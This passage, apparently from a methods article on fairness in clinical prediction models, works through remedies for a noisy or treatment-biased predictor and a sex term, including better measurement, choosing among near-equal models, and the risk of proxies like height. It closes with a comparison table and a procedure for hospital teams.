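If a predictor is suspect because it is noisy, taking another reading may help more than any change to the model. In the earlier example, the marker's true level averages 60 in men and 30 in women. If half of the variation in readings within each sex is error (γ = 0.5), the best guesses of the true level for a man and a woman with the same reading differ by 15. Averaging two readings with independent errors raises γ to 2/3 and narrows the difference to 10. Averaging four raises γ to 0.8 and narrows the difference to 6.

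A more accurate test has the same effect. In the example cohort, replacing a marker test that is wrong for 25% of patients with one that is wrong for 10% lowers the effect of being male from about 11 points to 7, and average predictions stay right for both sexes. Kidney researchers have shown a similar effect in patients, where equations based on cystatin C need a much smaller adjustment for sex than those based on creatinine.

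Measuring a predictor more precisely doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A more exact record of antibiotic prescriptions would still reflect doctors' suspicions. A better replacement would measure the illness itself before treatment begins, such as the patient's temperature on arrival. The developer also has to check that the new measurement means the same thing in women and men, because if it doesn't, the model will need a sex term to correct for the difference.

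### Choose among models that predict almost equally well

Very different models often predict about equally well. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports AUCs on the pneumonia data of 0.850 for XGBoost, 0.845 for a random forest and 0.853 for an additive model. One reason is that correlated inputs can replace each other. Another is that a model's error barely changes when its coefficients move slightly away from their best values.

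When the marker is left out of the model in the example cohort, the best-fitting effect of sex is 14 points, but any value between about 5 and 23 worsens the Brier score by at most about 1%. A developer who accepts that loss could choose the model with an effect of 5. However, its predictions would average 4.5 points too high for women and 4.5 too low for men, which the overall score wouldn't show.

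Choosing the model that uses sex less makes sense if it is equally accurate and well calibrated within each sex, perhaps because it makes better use of a second blood test. The developer should also check that it doesn't rely on a proxy such as height instead. Sometimes all the candidates share a flaw, as with the three pneumonia models, which all predicted an implausible fall in risk after age 100.

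One of the seven data scientists whom Wang, Kale and colleagues interviewed already chooses models this way, training several versions with different settings and keeping those that are accurate and follow the expected trends. The data scientist considered this more objective than editing curves by hand.

In medicine, Neufang and colleagues' 2026 Alzheimer's study and FAIM also chose among trained models, but their criterion was smaller differences between groups, which isn't the same as a smaller effect of sex. Whatever the criterion, a developer should test the chosen model on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

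### Remove sex as well

Removing both the marker and sex from the model guarantees that switching a patient's recorded sex won't change the prediction, but other inputs may act as proxies for sex. Suppose the example cohort's records also show whether each patient is tall, and that 80% of the men and 20% of the women are. Suppose too that, among patients of the same sex, height is unrelated to the marker, *Z* and the outcome.

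Height has no effect on the model's predictions when sex is included. If the developer removes sex, the model predicts an average risk of 33% for tall patients and 25% for short ones. The actual risk is 22% for tall women and 36% for short men, so the model overestimates risk for tall women and underestimates it for short men, by about 11 points each.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes between whether an input could act as a proxy and whether the model uses it as one. Height is equally correlated with sex whether or not the model includes sex, but only the model without sex uses height as a proxy. A developer can detect this by fitting the model with and without sex and comparing the effects of the other inputs. Height's effect, for example, rises from 0 to 8 points when sex is removed. Several inputs may also form a proxy together. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in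 Linear Regression Models* (2018) gives an efficient way to search a linear model for parts that both influence its output and are associated with a protected attribute.

A simpler test can give the wrong answer. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that if a hiring model is equally accurate with and without an input correlated with sex, the model without it is the less discriminatory alternative. In the example cohort, if the model omits sex, height improves accuracy and the developer would keep it, although height helps only by revealing patients' sex. If the model includes sex, height adds nothing and the developer would drop it.

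A developer who wants the predictions to ignore sex can instead train the model with sex included and then average its predictions over both sexes, as Lindholm and colleagues do. Height then keeps its true effect of zero, but the average prediction for each sex is still 7 points off.

Doctors can also see a patient's sex even if the model doesn't use it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) analyses a decision-maker who has mistaken beliefs about groups and receives predictions from a machine. Excluding a protected attribute or its close proxies can make disparities worse, because the predictions then give the decision-maker less information about how the groups really differ. This is a theoretical result, but a doctor who knows that a risk score leaves out sex might well adjust the score by guesswork.

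### How the remedies compare

| Remedy in the example cohort | Effect of being male (points) | Average error within each sex (points) | Evidence from patients' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the marker and refit | 14 | 0 | Several studies, none of which measured the effect of sex before and after |
| Delete the marker's term after training | 2 | 6 | Doctors edited pneumonia, sepsis and readmission models, but didn't measure the effect of sex |
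| Average the marker out | 2 | 6 | Argued for by analogy; the tests above average out the protected attribute |
| Use a test that is wrong for 10% of patients instead of 25% | 7 | 0 | Kidney equations |
| Choose a model with a Brier score within 1% of the best | As low as 5 | Up to 4.5 | Two studies chose models for fairness between groups, not for a smaller effect of sex |
| Remove the marker and sex | 0 | 7 | Studies of models without race or without sex |

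### A procedure for a hospital team

1. Before fitting anything, write down why the predictor is suspect. If it is noisy, look for a better measurement. If it reflects treatment, as asthma did, past outcomes can't show which model is right, and doctors will have to judge what would happen without that treatment. If some clinics can't measure it, keep the original model for those that can.
2. Fit the alternatives on the same patients. Include the original model, a refitted one with its inputs selected afresh, one with the predictor edited or averaged out and, if possible, one with a better measurement. Set some patients aside for a final check.
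3. Switch each patient's recorded sex and compare the average change in predicted risk, in percentage points, across the models. For a model without sex, add sex, refit, and see which other effects change.
4. Check calibration separately in women and men, and count the missed cases in each at the threshold the hospital will use. Give the numbers of patients as well as the percentages. If the records include the suspect predictor, repeat the check among patients who have it.
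5. Choose a model. If the recorded outcomes are trustworthy and no better measurement exists, the refitted model is usually a better choice than an edited or averaged-out one, because its average predictions are right for both sexes. If the original model does much better than either and the objection to the predictor is weak, keep the original.
6. Record the reason for the change, the alternatives and their results, who made the decision, and when the team will review it.

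GAM Changer partly automates the last step. It saves every edit with the time and an explanation, lets users reverse it, and requires them to confirm all edits before saving the model. These safeguards don't prevent bad edits, and one of the data scientists who tried the program worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted instead of letting the model learn from the data. The record at least lets someone else see what an editor changed and challenge it.
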